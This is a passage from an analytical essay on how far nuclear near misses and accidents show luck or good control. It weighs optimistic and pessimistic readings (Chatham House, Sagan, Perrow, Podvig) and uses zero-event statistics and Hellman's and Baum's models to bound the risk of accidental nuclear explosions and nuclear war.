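The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is the 2014 Chatham House report by Lewis and colleagues. It covers 13 cases from 1962 to 2002, including the famous false alarms, the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, and two crises between India and Pakistan. Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of a misjudgment or misperception, and left out weapons accidents such as Goldsboro. For each case, they examined what led to the danger and what prevented nuclear use.

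Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that inadvertent nuclear use is more probable than most people had thought. They acknowledge that secrecy left many of the cases poorly documented, and that the 13 might be a complete list or "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg". Countries that release more information also look more dangerous than countries that hide their mistakes.

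The study's choice of cases creates a bigger problem. It left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because the escalation did not come from misperception, and because it focused on how human factors such as prudent judgment had prevented nuclear use. Cases selected partly because they involve individual judgment can't show that individual judgment is what usually prevents a disaster.

The finding that the probability is "not zero" is also rather weak. It is a fair reply to the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, whom Sagan quotes as writing that the chance of a conflict between two countries becoming nuclear "decreases to zero when all nations are nuclear armed". But few people make so strong a claim, and 13 stories without a common measure of closeness can't show whether the chance was large or barely above zero.

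However, their policy advice does not depend much on this. They define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, so even an unlikely nuclear war is a high risk. Even if Tertrais is right that none of the incidents came very close, it would still make sense to give leaders more time to decide.

Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House researchers, develops the argument about luck further in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, which argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. The article examines three failures to learn from past crises and finds that some sources of this overconfidence are particularly acute in France. A government that survives a crisis by chance but credits its own skill has little reason to behave differently next time.

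Pelopidas also worked with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow on counterfactuals, which involve changing a detail of what happened and working out what would plausibly have followed. In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow (2023) concludes that the risks of unintended escalation were higher than people generally assume. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of historians' work, finds that recent histories also tend to treat the crisis as "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe" and no longer as an American victory.

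Counterfactuals are useful for showing that a disaster was possible, but much less useful for estimating how likely it was, because each imagined step away from the real events is less certain than the one before.

Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a research group in Washington, considered the usual explanations in a piece for Arms Control Wonk. He looked at deterrence, diplomacy, the humanity of people like Petrov, and luck, and found none of them good enough. Deterrence might explain why leaders held back, but it can't explain why bombs did not explode in crashes. Luck seemed implausible to him after so many accidents, and he asked, "Does every roll of the dice come up seven?" He ended by inviting readers to consider the question with whatever deity they pray to.

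But a long run of harmless accidents is astonishing only if each one was likely to end in disaster. If the chance of disaster was one in a thousand each time, the probability of 30 harmless accidents in a row would be about 97 percent. Krepon treated luck as if it always meant an improbable outcome.

### What counts as luck

An outcome was lucky if something that nobody controlled or planned could easily have gone another way, and the outcome would then have been different. By this definition, a lucky outcome can also be likely. Someone who crosses a quiet road blindfolded and survives has been lucky, even if nine out of ten people would survive.

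The June 1980 false alarm is a good test of the optimistic view. Officers recognized the faulty chip's error because the military had given them separate sensor data and trained them to compare it with the displays. Good control contributed more than luck that night, but it was lucky that the chip failed when no real Soviet missiles were in the air, which made the officers' task easier.

Submarine B-59 is a better case for the pessimists. If Ketov's account is right, a signaling officer in the stairway kept Captain Savitsky from going below to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Nobody had put the officer there for that purpose, so this was luck. Arkhipov's calm was a skill, but the navy was lucky that he was on that submarine. There were four submarines and only one brigade chief of staff, and the Soviet navy had no known plan to station a second senior officer beside each captain to guard against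 the captain's mistakes.

A good decision by one person can therefore be good luck for the organization. Much of the dispute between Tertrais and the Chatham House report comes from this. Tertrais counts prudent people as part of the reason nuclear weapons have been safe. In the report, Lewis and colleagues see some of the same prudence as luck, because it was often "in disobedience of protocol" and so can't be credited to the official procedures.

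One way to tell good control from good luck would be to find out whether most people in the same job would have made the same decision. We can rarely know, because usually only one officer was on duty. But when a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent a false alert order to about 30 Soviet missile command centers, all but one ignored it. That suggests good judgment was common in the Soviet missile forces.

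The same event also gives some reason to worry. If each center has a one in 30 chance of obeying a false order, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of 30 centers will obey. One such mistake hardly matters if the order is to go on alert, but it could be enough to start a nuclear war if the order is to launch.

### Two theories of organizations

The dispute about luck is partly about what large organizations can do. According to high reliability theory, an organization can run a very dangerous technology for a long time with almost no serious accidents. Sagan writes that it would need to install backup safety devices, learn from its mistakes, and use training and discipline to build a culture in which people take reliability seriously.

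Normal accident theory is more pessimistic. It comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* deals with technologies such as nuclear power plants, chemical plants and oil tankers. Perrow argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in any system with two features:

- **Interactive complexity:** the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand.
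- **Tight coupling:** each step quickly leads to the next in a fixed order, leaving little slack in which to stop and correct a mistake.

A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex, because a watchmaker knows how each of its many parts affects the others. *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, The Nation's review of Schlosser's book, describes nuclear weapons systems as complex because their parts, including the people who manage them, interact in ways that are hard to understand. At Damascus, for example, routine maintenance with the wrong tool led to a missile explosion.

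Nuclear forces have both features. They need large numbers of sensors, computers, weapons and people, and the military makes them fast so that they can fire before an attack destroys them. Most industries could reduce tight coupling by slowing down, but a country that wants to keep the option of launch on warning can't slow down much.

Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* and added an argument about politics within organizations. Some members care most about safety, and others about output, their own unit's budget or their careers. Sagan thinks these conflicting interests can undermine each of the methods that high reliability theory recommends.

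Backup devices make a system more complicated, and they can all fail together. Organizations sometimes add them because they need to be seen doing something after an accident, or because a unit wants more money and staff. Backups can also make people careless. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan calls this "the problem of redundancy problem" and gives the 2007 flight from Minot as an example. Nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The pilots did not know they were carrying nuclear weapons, so they would not have followed the emergency procedures for them if the bomber had got into trouble.

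Learning suffers because senior officers would rather blame an operator than change a procedure. Changing a procedure is more expensive and might make them look responsible. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting mistakes. After the Damascus explosion, the Air Force blamed David Livingston, the airman who died, for switching on a fan without orders. Jeff Kennedy, who had gone into the complex with Livingston, strongly disputed this. Earlier that night, senior officers at Strategic Air Command had overruled the local commander's plan to open the silo door and release the fuel vapor, because they feared that an explosion would then throw the warhead out of the silo. The missile exploded anyway and threw the warhead out.

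A strong culture can produce discipline, but it can also lead people to protect the organization's reputation. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously violated the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently. Sagan reports that when investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the violation from higher authorities.

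Rowan writes that there are no known close calls involving an unauthorized launch. Malmstrom may be no exception, since there is no sign that anyone there wanted to launch a missile without orders. But for a time the officers' good sense was the main protection against such a launch, and their superiors did not know this.

### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's most striking example of a safeguard that created a new danger is the bomber mission over Thule, Greenland. In the late 1950s the United States began building radars, including one at Thule, to warn of Soviet missiles, and planned to get its bombers into the air on warning. But if the radar at Thule went silent, commanders would not know whether communications had failed or a Soviet attack had destroyed the base.

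NORAD dealt with this by installing sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted even more certainty and a source of warning that it controlled itself. It kept a B-52 circling over Thule so the crew could report whether the base was still there.

The B-52 belonged to the airborne alert force, so it carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed onto the base and one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have reported the explosion, and the B-52 would not have answered its radio. Commanders would have had three apparently separate signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by one American accident. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at Strategic Air Command headquarters had imagined this.

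The bomber that crashed in January 1968 was on this mission, but it missed the base and its bombs produced no nuclear yield. Even a nuclear explosion would not necessarily have led to war, because the warning radars in Alaska and England would have shown no missiles, and bombers that had taken off could have turned back. Sagan found a dangerous connection that the planners had missed, but he did not show that the crash nearly started a war.

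Even after the crash and the end of airborne alert, Strategic Air Command continued to plan for nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in future crises. A supporter of high reliability theory could also say that the mistake was easy to fix, since the aircraft was there to watch the base and could have done that without bombs, but Strategic Air Command did not draw this lesson. This failure is better evidence for Sagan's view than the original oversight, because a bomber had already crashed on that mission, whereas anyone can fail to foresee an odd combination of events.

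### What a caught error is evidence of

A caught error is evidence that one safeguard worked and that something before it failed. Optimists tend to emphasize the safeguard that worked, while pessimists tend to emphasize the earlier failure.

Simon Beard, who studies the risk of human extinction, gives weight to both control and luck. Beard argues that near misses are "a systemic feature" of nuclear weapons rather than freak accidents. Most of the steps that could lead to nuclear war have happened, but one has rarely led to the next because "cool heads tend to prevail".

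It also matters which safeguard caught the error. American duty officers dismissed nearly all of the thousands of signals they discussed in 1979 and the first half of 1980, which is strong evidence that they were good at judging them. None of the four events that led to a threat assessment conference went on to a missile attack conference, but four events are weak evidence. Even if each had had a one in two chance of going further, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four stopped there.

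A long list of caught errors gives a good idea of how well the early safeguards work, because people use them constantly. It is much weaker evidence about the last safeguards, which have hardly ever been needed. Nobody knows how a president would respond to a convincing false alarm, because as far as we know no American president has had to respond to one.

The number of safeguards left also matters. Petrov's alarm and the Goldsboro accident both ended safely, but if Podvig is right, Petrov's alarm is evidence of a system with safeguards to spare, and Goldsboro of one with almost none left.

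### Predictions that can be checked

The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is compatible with both theories. High reliability theory allows for an organization that never has a catastrophe. Normal accident theory predicts that one will happen eventually but not when, so no number of safe years can refute it. The theories make different predictions about smaller errors, and these are easier to check.

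| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do similar errors recur? | Seldom, because organizations learn | Often, because learning is limited | Simulated attacks caused false alarms at NORAD in 1962 and 1979 |
| Do safeguards cause new dangers? | Seldom | Sometimes | The Thule bomber, and the NORAD line checks that caused the June 1980 alarm |
| Do people report mistakes? | Usually | Often not | The altered evidence at Malmstrom |
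| Will there be a catastrophe? | It is avoidable | It will happen eventually | None so far, which fits both |

The repeated false alarm at NORAD is a problem for the optimists. Officers mistook a simulated attack for a real one during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the same organization did so again 17 years later. The equipment had changed, so the fault was not exactly the same, but both times a basic precaution, keeping test data off live displays, had failed.

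Sagan found a similar pattern in other operations from the missile crisis. Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody seems to have considered that Soviet intelligence might learn about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. The military did not change the procedures that led to such incidents, and American commanders repeated similar risky operations in a brief nuclear alert during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war.

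The June 1980 alarm and the one at Volk Field, which came from a system meant to protect the bases from sabotage, both support Sagan's point about safeguards. But they don't prove that extra safeguards do more harm than good, because an accident that a safeguard prevents may leave no trace to investigate, unlike one it causes.

There is also real evidence that people learned from these incidents. NORAD changed its message format after June 1980, and Podvig notes that after the 1995 alarm Norway changed how it notified other countries of rocket launches. The official American list has no accidents after 1980. In The American Scholar, Sagan himself credits Damascus and other accidents with important safety improvements, including missiles with solid fuel and the strong links and weak links in warheads. He may give the accidents too much credit, since Sandia's engineers had been working on those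 links for years before the Damascus explosion.

The United States seems to have learned more about weapons than about operations. Engineers can burn a component in a laboratory, measure what happens and design a better one, but nobody can realistically test how a whole command system behaves in a crisis. Learning about operations is even harder when an organization hides its mistakes.

It is not yet clear whether the Soviet Union and Russia owe their record to good control or good luck. Podvig concludes that the record is not enough to tell definitively whether the institutions that manage nuclear weapons learn from past events. They may have learned some lessons internally, but outsiders don't know whether they did. The Soviet missile forces had no known silo explosions after 1967, which suggests learning but could also be due to better missiles or missing reports.

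Neither optimists nor pessimists can use the Soviet record to prove their view of whether organizations correct their mistakes. Podvig leans toward normal accident theory because nuclear command systems appear to be complex and tightly coupled, but that is a judgment about how the systems are built rather than a finding about how often they fail.

The Soviet case also weakens one of Sagan's arguments. He treats the United States as a hard test for his theory because its military is professional and under strong civilian control. If American forces had these problems, he argues, other countries would probably have worse ones. But the Soviet Union was safer in at least one respect, because its bombers did not fly patrols with nuclear weapons.

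### Whether the causes will last

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is the hardest to defend. Even if Tertrais is right that prudence and design prevented disaster in every past case, the risk will stay low only if future leaders are equally prudent and the same protections remain in place.

Such protections can weaken. Podvig considers the Soviet policy of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating perhaps the most important protection against false alarms, but Russia's doctrine now allows launch on warning.

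Newer nuclear powers may also differ from the older ones. Waltz asks why they should have more trouble than the United States and the Soviet Union, which managed crude weapons during their most hostile years. Sagan answers that poorer countries may be unable to afford good safety devices. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design used so much uranium that the weapon would have been on the verge of going off even on a workbench. Iraq never built it, so the design shows only what a new nuclear power might be willing to build.

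The risk of nuclear war depends on leaders as well as weapons. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that many new nuclear powers have personal regimes, in which institutions and public opinion do little to restrain the leader. An overconfident leader in such a country has more freedom to act on a bad judgment. Waltz's argument depends on leaders being sensitive to the consequences of war and also estimating the risks reasonably well.

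Sagan thinks, though, that the old nuclear powers should copy the new ones in one respect. Some newer nuclear states have had small arsenals and stored the parts of their weapons separately, away from the missiles and aircraft. He would like the United States and Russia to do the same, and to have civilian organizations control the warheads. This would loosen the tight coupling that makes errors dangerous, because crews would need time to assemble a weapon before anyone could use it by mistake.

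The drawback is that the weapons would be slower to use and perhaps easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Podvig doubts that technical or organizational changes can ever remove the danger completely. He argues that any value nuclear weapons have for a government comes from the believable risk that it will use them. A government can make its weapons much safer, but not perfectly safe if it still expects other countries to fear them.

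## What zero accidental nuclear explosions can show

Optimists and pessimists agree that no accidental nuclear explosion is known to have happened. How strong this is as evidence of safety depends on exposure, the number of chances there were for such an explosion. Zero explosions in three million accidents would be very strong evidence, but three accidents would be too few to show much.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a new practice has not yet harmed anyone. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that puts low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors. If the first 100 come to no harm, the risk is low but not necessarily zero. Even if each patient had a 1 in 100 chance of cardiac arrest, a group of 100 would still get through without one more than a third of the time.

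### The 95 percent limit

Suppose that every accident has the same chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear explosion, and that the accidents are independent. One accident ends without an explosion with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* accidents in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 percent limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

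(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. Unless *n* is very small, the answer is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For the 32 accidents on the official American list, the limit is 8.9 percent. If the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident had been higher than that, 32 accidents without one would have been quite surprising. The limit is not an estimate of the danger, and the real chance could be far lower. But the absence of explosions does not show that the chance is zero, just as Carter and Woolson warn that a small study that finds no harm does not show that a treatment is harmless.

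But the 16 accidents in which a nuclear explosion was impossible should not count. Counting only the other 16 raises the limit to 17 percent.

That is about the risk in a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who used the same comparison after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded: "the fact that the first shot got off safely is little comfort". Someone who played 16 rounds, spinning the cylinder each time, would have a 5.4 percent chance of surviving. That is just above the usual 5 percent cutoff, so the list can't quite rule out that each of the 16 accidents was as dangerous as one round. Hardly anyone thinks they were, but that is because of what is known about how the weapons work, not because of the number of accidents.

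The limit changes a great deal with what one counts as a trial.

| Trial | Number of trials | 95 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed accident | 32 | 8.9% per accident |
| Listed accident in which a nuclear explosion was not impossible | 16 | 17% per accident |
| Weapon in one of those 16 accidents | At least 31 | 9.2% per weapon |
| Weapon whose high explosive detonated with nuclear material inside, or possibly inside | 6 or 7 | 35–39% per weapon |
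| Weapon in an accident or incident, 1950–1968 | At least 1,200 | 0.25% per weapon |
| One weapon in the US stockpile for one year | 1.08 million | 2.8 in a million per weapon-year |

The row with six or seven weapons gives the most direct test of one-point safety in real accidents, but a very weak one. This evidence alone cannot rule out a one-in-three chance of a nuclear yield when a weapon's high explosive goes off.

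The figure of 1,200 weapons comes from a 1970 report ordered by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most weapon safety devices. According to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) with Eric Schlosser, the report classed these accidents and incidents as "significant".

The last row uses official stockpile totals from the U.S. Department of Energy. *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives them for 1945 to 1961, and *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) continues them to September 2023. The yearly totals add up to 1,078,223 weapon-years.

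A limit of 2.8 in a million still allows considerable risk when there are thousands of weapons. At that rate, the 31,255 weapons of 1967, the largest US stockpile ever, would have had about an 8 percent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in a year. The 3,748 weapons of 2023 would have about a 1 percent chance each year, or roughly 40 percent over 50 years. The real risk is probably much lower, but counting weapon-years can't show that.

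All these limits express nearly the same thing, because multiplying any of them by its number of trials gives about three, or slightly less where there are few trials. The absence of explosions makes it implausible that the danger was high enough for us to expect more than about three. Dividing three by 1,200 weapons or a million weapon-years gives a more reassuring percentage than dividing it by 16 accidents, but it adds little evidence.

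### Comparison with the safety goals

About three million weapons would have to go through accidents without a nuclear explosion to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk per weapon meets the American goal of one in a million. The 16 relevant accidents from 1950 to 1980 involved at least 31 weapons, or about one a year, and at that rate it would take about three million years to reach the required number.

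The goal for normal conditions, a one-in-a-billion chance of an explosion per weapon lifetime, is even harder to confirm, because that would take three billion lifetimes without an explosion. If a lifetime is 20 years, a stockpile of today's size would need 16 million years to accumulate that many.

The table below shows how likely 16 accidents without a nuclear explosion would be for different levels of danger.

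| Chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident | Chance that 16 accidents cause none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0015% |
| 1 in 5 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.998% |

So the accidents are good evidence that a nuclear weapon in a crash or fire is unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion, and even that the chance is lower than one in five. But they are weak evidence about whether a weapon meets the goal or is 10,000 times too dangerous. Suppose someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in a million. After learning about all 16 accidents, that person should still give one in 100 a probability of 46 percent.

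At least one official estimate looks too pessimistic. A 1950s study implied that an atomic bomb was certain to go off by accident every decade. The study's estimate for a hydrogen bomb, a one in five chance per decade, is harder to dismiss, because a decade without an explosion would still have been the most likely result.

Officials have also made claims that were far too confident. Weaver quotes military statements that an accidental nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible" or that its chances were so remote "that they can be ruled out completely". When Sandia set up a safety department in the late 1960s, its engineers found that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistically significant conclusion. That is still true, since the official list has only one accident after 1968.

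Confidence in the one in a million figure therefore has to come from tests of parts. The Los Alamos Study Group quotes a 1990 panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, which concluded that a single strong link, the switch that blocks stray electricity, can isolate a warhead with less than a one in a thousand chance of failure. Engineers could support that figure with about 3,000 tests in which no link failed. But the one in a million figure also assumes that two links fail independently. Engineers have to rely on physics and judgment for that assumption, because proving it by testing both links together would again take about three million trials.

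Elise Rowan, in her chapter for Ahn and colleagues, points out that the laboratories and departments that assess the safety of American nuclear weapons each year also build and deploy them, and so have an interest in finding a low risk. She gives an example from another field of how arbitrary risk estimates can be. An analyst put the chance that a navy operator would make a mistake with a power button at one in a million because the operator was well trained, but offered no supporting evidence.

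Real crashes and fires include combinations of events that nobody thought of, which calculations leave out. A presentation by Sandia National Laboratories, for example, applies the goal to each "credible accident", so the goal covers only accidents that engineers consider credible. Enough real accidents would be a better test than any analysis, but there have been too few.

### Unequal accidents

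The formula assumes that all accidents are equally dangerous, which is false. The limit still holds for the average chance of an explosion per accident, because a record of no explosions is less likely when the chances are unequal than when every accident has the average chance. For example, if two accidents each had a one in two chance of causing an explosion, there would be a one in four chance that neither did. If one were harmless and the other certain to cause an explosion, the average would be the same, but there would always be an explosion.

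We can't infer the risk of the worst accident from the limit on the average risk. Suppose four of the 16 accidents each had a one in two chance of causing a nuclear explosion, and the other 12 had no chance of causing one. There would still have been about a 6 percent chance of no explosion in any of the 16. The other accidents therefore can't settle whether Goldsboro had a one in two chance of ending in a nuclear explosion.

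Minor incidents add little information for the same reason. Counting all 1,200 weapons lowers the limit on the average risk to 0.25 percent, but if only 30 of them were in any real danger, the limit for those 30 is still almost 10 percent.

Minor incidents are not always easy to identify. Schlosser lists several incidents that the Pentagon did not consider serious enough to report to Sandia's safety officials. In one, an aircraft carrier's elevator crushed a Boar missile, and in another, smoke poured from the warhead of a Nike missile after a short circuit. Both incidents sound like real tests of a weapon's safety, and nobody knows how many more there were.

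A frightening accident can also be a poor test of weapon safety. According to the William J. Perry Project, fire engulfed a B-52 carrying 12 hydrogen bombs and nuclear missiles at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1980 and burned for over three hours. The official list leaves this fire out, so presumably none of the weapons burned. If so, it was a very narrow escape, but it provided no evidence of how those weapons behave in a fire.

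### Weapons that fail together

Weapons in the same accident are not independent trials. The four bombs at Thule went through the same crash and fire, and a flaw in one would probably have been in all four. The 16 accidents therefore count as somewhere between 16 and 31 independent trials.

The National Security Archive describes a recurring worry in the 1960s and 1970s that an accidental detonation could set off nearby weapons, for example in the same bomber or storage building. Engineers called this effect POPCORN. Los Alamos studied it in 1960 and again in 1975, when a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission conceded that "there may be a problem". The effect could make an accident with several weapons much worse, though it would not make the first explosion more likely.

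### Changes in weapons and exposure

The list also includes very different weapons, some from before the military dealt with the doubts about one-point safety, so an average over all of them doesn't describe any particular weapon.

The modern system of strong links and weak links entered the stockpile in 1977. Only one accident on the list happened after that, at Damascus in 1980, and it involved an older warhead. No listed accident has therefore tested a weapon with the modern system, so the list can't put an upper limit on the chance that an accident would cause such a weapon to produce a nuclear explosion.

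Modern weapons are almost certainly safer than the ones in the accidents. The Los Alamos Study Group argued in 1995 that the danger of accidentally activating a weapon's firing circuits was "a problem that has been solved", because the military was retiring the last weapons without the modern system. That may well be true, but the argument rests on engineering, not on the lack of accidental nuclear explosions. Five years earlier, Drell's panel had found that some weapons were less safe from accidental detonation than people had thought, even though 40 years of accidents had caused no nuclear explosion.

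The weapons' exposure to accidents has changed even more than the weapons themselves. About 74 percent of all American weapon-years came after 1968, when airborne alert ended, but only one of the 32 listed accidents did. The rate fell from about one listed accident per 9,000 weapon-years to one in almost 800,000.

A year in a bunker is a much easier test of a weapon's safety than a year of flights in a B-52, so most of those million weapon-years were not very demanding. Counting only the years up to 1968 raises the limit from 2.8 to about 11 in a million per weapon-year.

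The fall in exposure is the best reason to think that an accidental nuclear explosion is less likely now. The yearly risk is the number of accidents per year multiplied by the chance that each one causes an explosion, so if accidents become 50 times rarer, the risk falls 50-fold even if the weapons are no safer. The American stockpile has also shrunk by 88 percent since 1967. But with so few accidents, each further year without an explosion is very weak evidence about how a weapon would behave in an accident.

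### From small explosions to nuclear war

One could also argue that large nuclear disasters must be very unlikely because even small ones have not happened. This kind of argument can be sound. If a road usually has ten minor collisions for every fatal crash, several years without a minor collision suggest that fatal crashes there are rare.

Applying the same argument to nuclear weapons requires assuming that accidental explosions and nuclear wars come from the same process, and that this process produces small disasters more often than large ones. Suppose it produces ten accidental explosions for every war, a ratio invented for illustration. There have been no accidental explosions in about 80 years, so the upper limit on their rate is three in that time. The upper limit for wars would be a tenth of that, or about one every 270 years.

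The absence of nuclear war since 1945, taken alone, supports only a weak upper limit on the risk, about 4 percent a year. This estimate is also open to survivorship bias, since a war might have left fewer people to make it. The argument from small disasters seems to lower the limit tenfold, but the whole improvement comes from the invented ratio. A ratio of 100 would lower the limit a hundredfold on the same evidence.

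The main mistake is to assume that accidental detonations and launches based on false warnings result from a single process. Rowan defines an accidental detonation as a malfunction of the warhead's own components, without the signals that normally arm and fire it. A launch based on a false warning, by contrast, "may be ordered rationally and follow procedure perfectly". Doubling the number of safety devices in every bomb would not make a president less likely to believe a false alarm, nor would perfect radars make a bomb in a burning aircraft less likely to detonate.

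The two risks are loosely related, because the same organizations look after the weapons and the warning systems. If bombs had gone off by accident every few years, it would be reasonable to doubt those organizations' competence at everything else, so the clean record is slight evidence that they are careful in general. But a country can also reduce one risk while increasing the other, as the United States did when it ended airborne alert.

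Mistaken wars probably would not usually be small, either. A computer fault can produce a false warning of two missiles or 2,200. Petrov doubted his alarm partly because it showed so few missiles, and a leader who believed an all-out attack was under way would have more reason to launch everything available. The most believable false alarms may therefore be the ones that would lead to the largest wars. If so, there might never be a small mistaken war to serve as a warning.

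An accidental explosion could still start a war, and the record of zero such explosions helps limit that risk. The yearly chance of such a war is the chance of an accidental explosion multiplied by the chance that it escalates. With an upper limit of three explosions in 80 years and an invented escalation probability of one in 20, that chance is at most about one in 530. It could be lower still if Podvig is right that such an explosion would probably not lead to war. The record does not limit the risk of a launch on a false alarm, or of a nuclear war that a leader starts on purpose.

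Any attempt to infer the risk of a mistaken nuclear war from smaller events should start with false alarms that led part of the way to one. Such alarms have occurred, as the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 show.

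## From near misses to a probability of nuclear war

Most attempts to turn near misses into a probability multiply two numbers:

yearly risk of nuclear war = near misses per year × escalation probability

The escalation probability is the chance that a near miss leads to nuclear war. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one near miss every five years and each has a 2 percent chance of escalating. The yearly risk is then 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percent. If that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18 percent.

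Historians can count the near misses they know about, but nobody can measure the probability that a near miss escalates to nuclear war, because none has. The rate of near misses and the probability of escalation also have to be based on the same definition of a near miss. A long list that includes minor scares gives a high rate and a low average chance of escalation, while a list with only the Cuban missile crisis gives a low rate and a much higher chance. Anyone who combines the rate from the long list with the escalation probability from the short one will overestimate the risk.

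### Hellman's coin

Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work on cryptography, thinks that counting only wars ignores most of the evidence. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. By 2021 the coin had landed on tails 66 times in a row, which leaves the chance of heads very uncertain. The way it landed gives more evidence. Tosses that all fell flat at once would suggest a coin heavily weighted toward tails, but a toss that teetered on its edge, as in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, suggests that heads is more likely than the record of tails implies.

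Hellman's model for this is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tires failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the other two steps from fires on other aircraft, and might have grounded the Concorde in time.

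This method works best when the early steps happen often enough to count and the later ones resemble events seen elsewhere. Neither is really true of nuclear war. One of the two officers involved on submarine B-59 wanted to use the nuclear torpedo, so Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance that the crew would have used it. He reasons similarly about a quarrel at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. One of the two generals was willing to take the risk, so Hellman starts from 50 percent.

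Counting officers like this is a poor way to estimate a probability. These stories are famous because two officers disagreed, so the method tends to give a high figure whatever the true risk was.

Hellman's overall estimate does not depend on those figures. He sets an upper and a lower bound on the yearly risk and takes the order of magnitude between them:

- **Upper bound, 10 percent a year.** At that rate, the chance of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war would have been about one in 1,000.
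- **Lower bound, 0.1 percent a year.** At that rate, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. One major crisis in 66 years suggests about 15 in 1,000 years, and Hellman thinks at least one of those would probably lead to war.

That leaves about 1 percent a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. Over an 85-year life, a risk of 1 percent a year amounts to a 57 percent chance of nuclear war. The low end of his range gives 25 percent and the high end gives 92 percent.

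The upper bound is solid, but the lower bound relies on a crisis rate estimated from a single event. One crisis in 66 years is statistically compatible with anything from one every 12 years to one every 2,600.

It is also hard to justify an estimate as high as 1 percent a year from the missile crisis alone. If one such crisis happened every 66 years, each would need a two in three chance of ending in nuclear war. Participants in the crisis gave lower figures. According to his speechwriter, Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100.

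| Chance that a crisis like that of 1962 leads to nuclear war | Yearly risk at one crisis every 66 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Bundy) | 0.015% |
| 1 in 3 (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2 (Kennedy's upper figure) | 0.76% |
| 2 in 3 | 1% |

Hellman could reply that smaller crises and false alarms, which he suggests including, add to the total. Kennedy's figures also fall inside Hellman's range. But someone who believes Bundy will get an estimate far below Hellman's lower bound, and we can't tell from the absence of war which of the two men was right.

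### Splitting the path into steps

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) has the most complete list of paths to nuclear war, with 14 scenarios on two main branches. On one branch, a country knowingly strikes first because a crisis or a conventional war has escalated. On the other, a country strikes first but believes it is retaliating. Its leaders may have believed a false alarm or mistaken an accidental, unauthorized or terrorist nuclear explosion for an attack.

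The model also separates a long-run rate from the probability in a particular year. Baum and colleagues explain the difference with baseball. When they wrote, the Cleveland team had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8 percent of the time, but bookmakers gave it a 17 percent chance for 2018 because it was strong that year. Similarly, the risk of nuclear war in a year with a serious crisis can differ greatly from the average risk since 1945.

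They collected 60 historical incidents to go with the model, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. They did not turn the list into a probability, because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, which they decided would take "considerable guesswork". They point out that experts who have studied the same incidents, such as Lewis and Tertrais, disagree about whether any came close.

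Their caution seems right. Splitting a path into steps makes clearer what we would need to know, but it doesn't give us the probabilities, and small disagreements about each step multiply. If a crisis has to pass through five steps, a 10 percent chance at each gives the whole path a chance of one in 100,000, while a 1 percent chance at each gives one in 10 billion.

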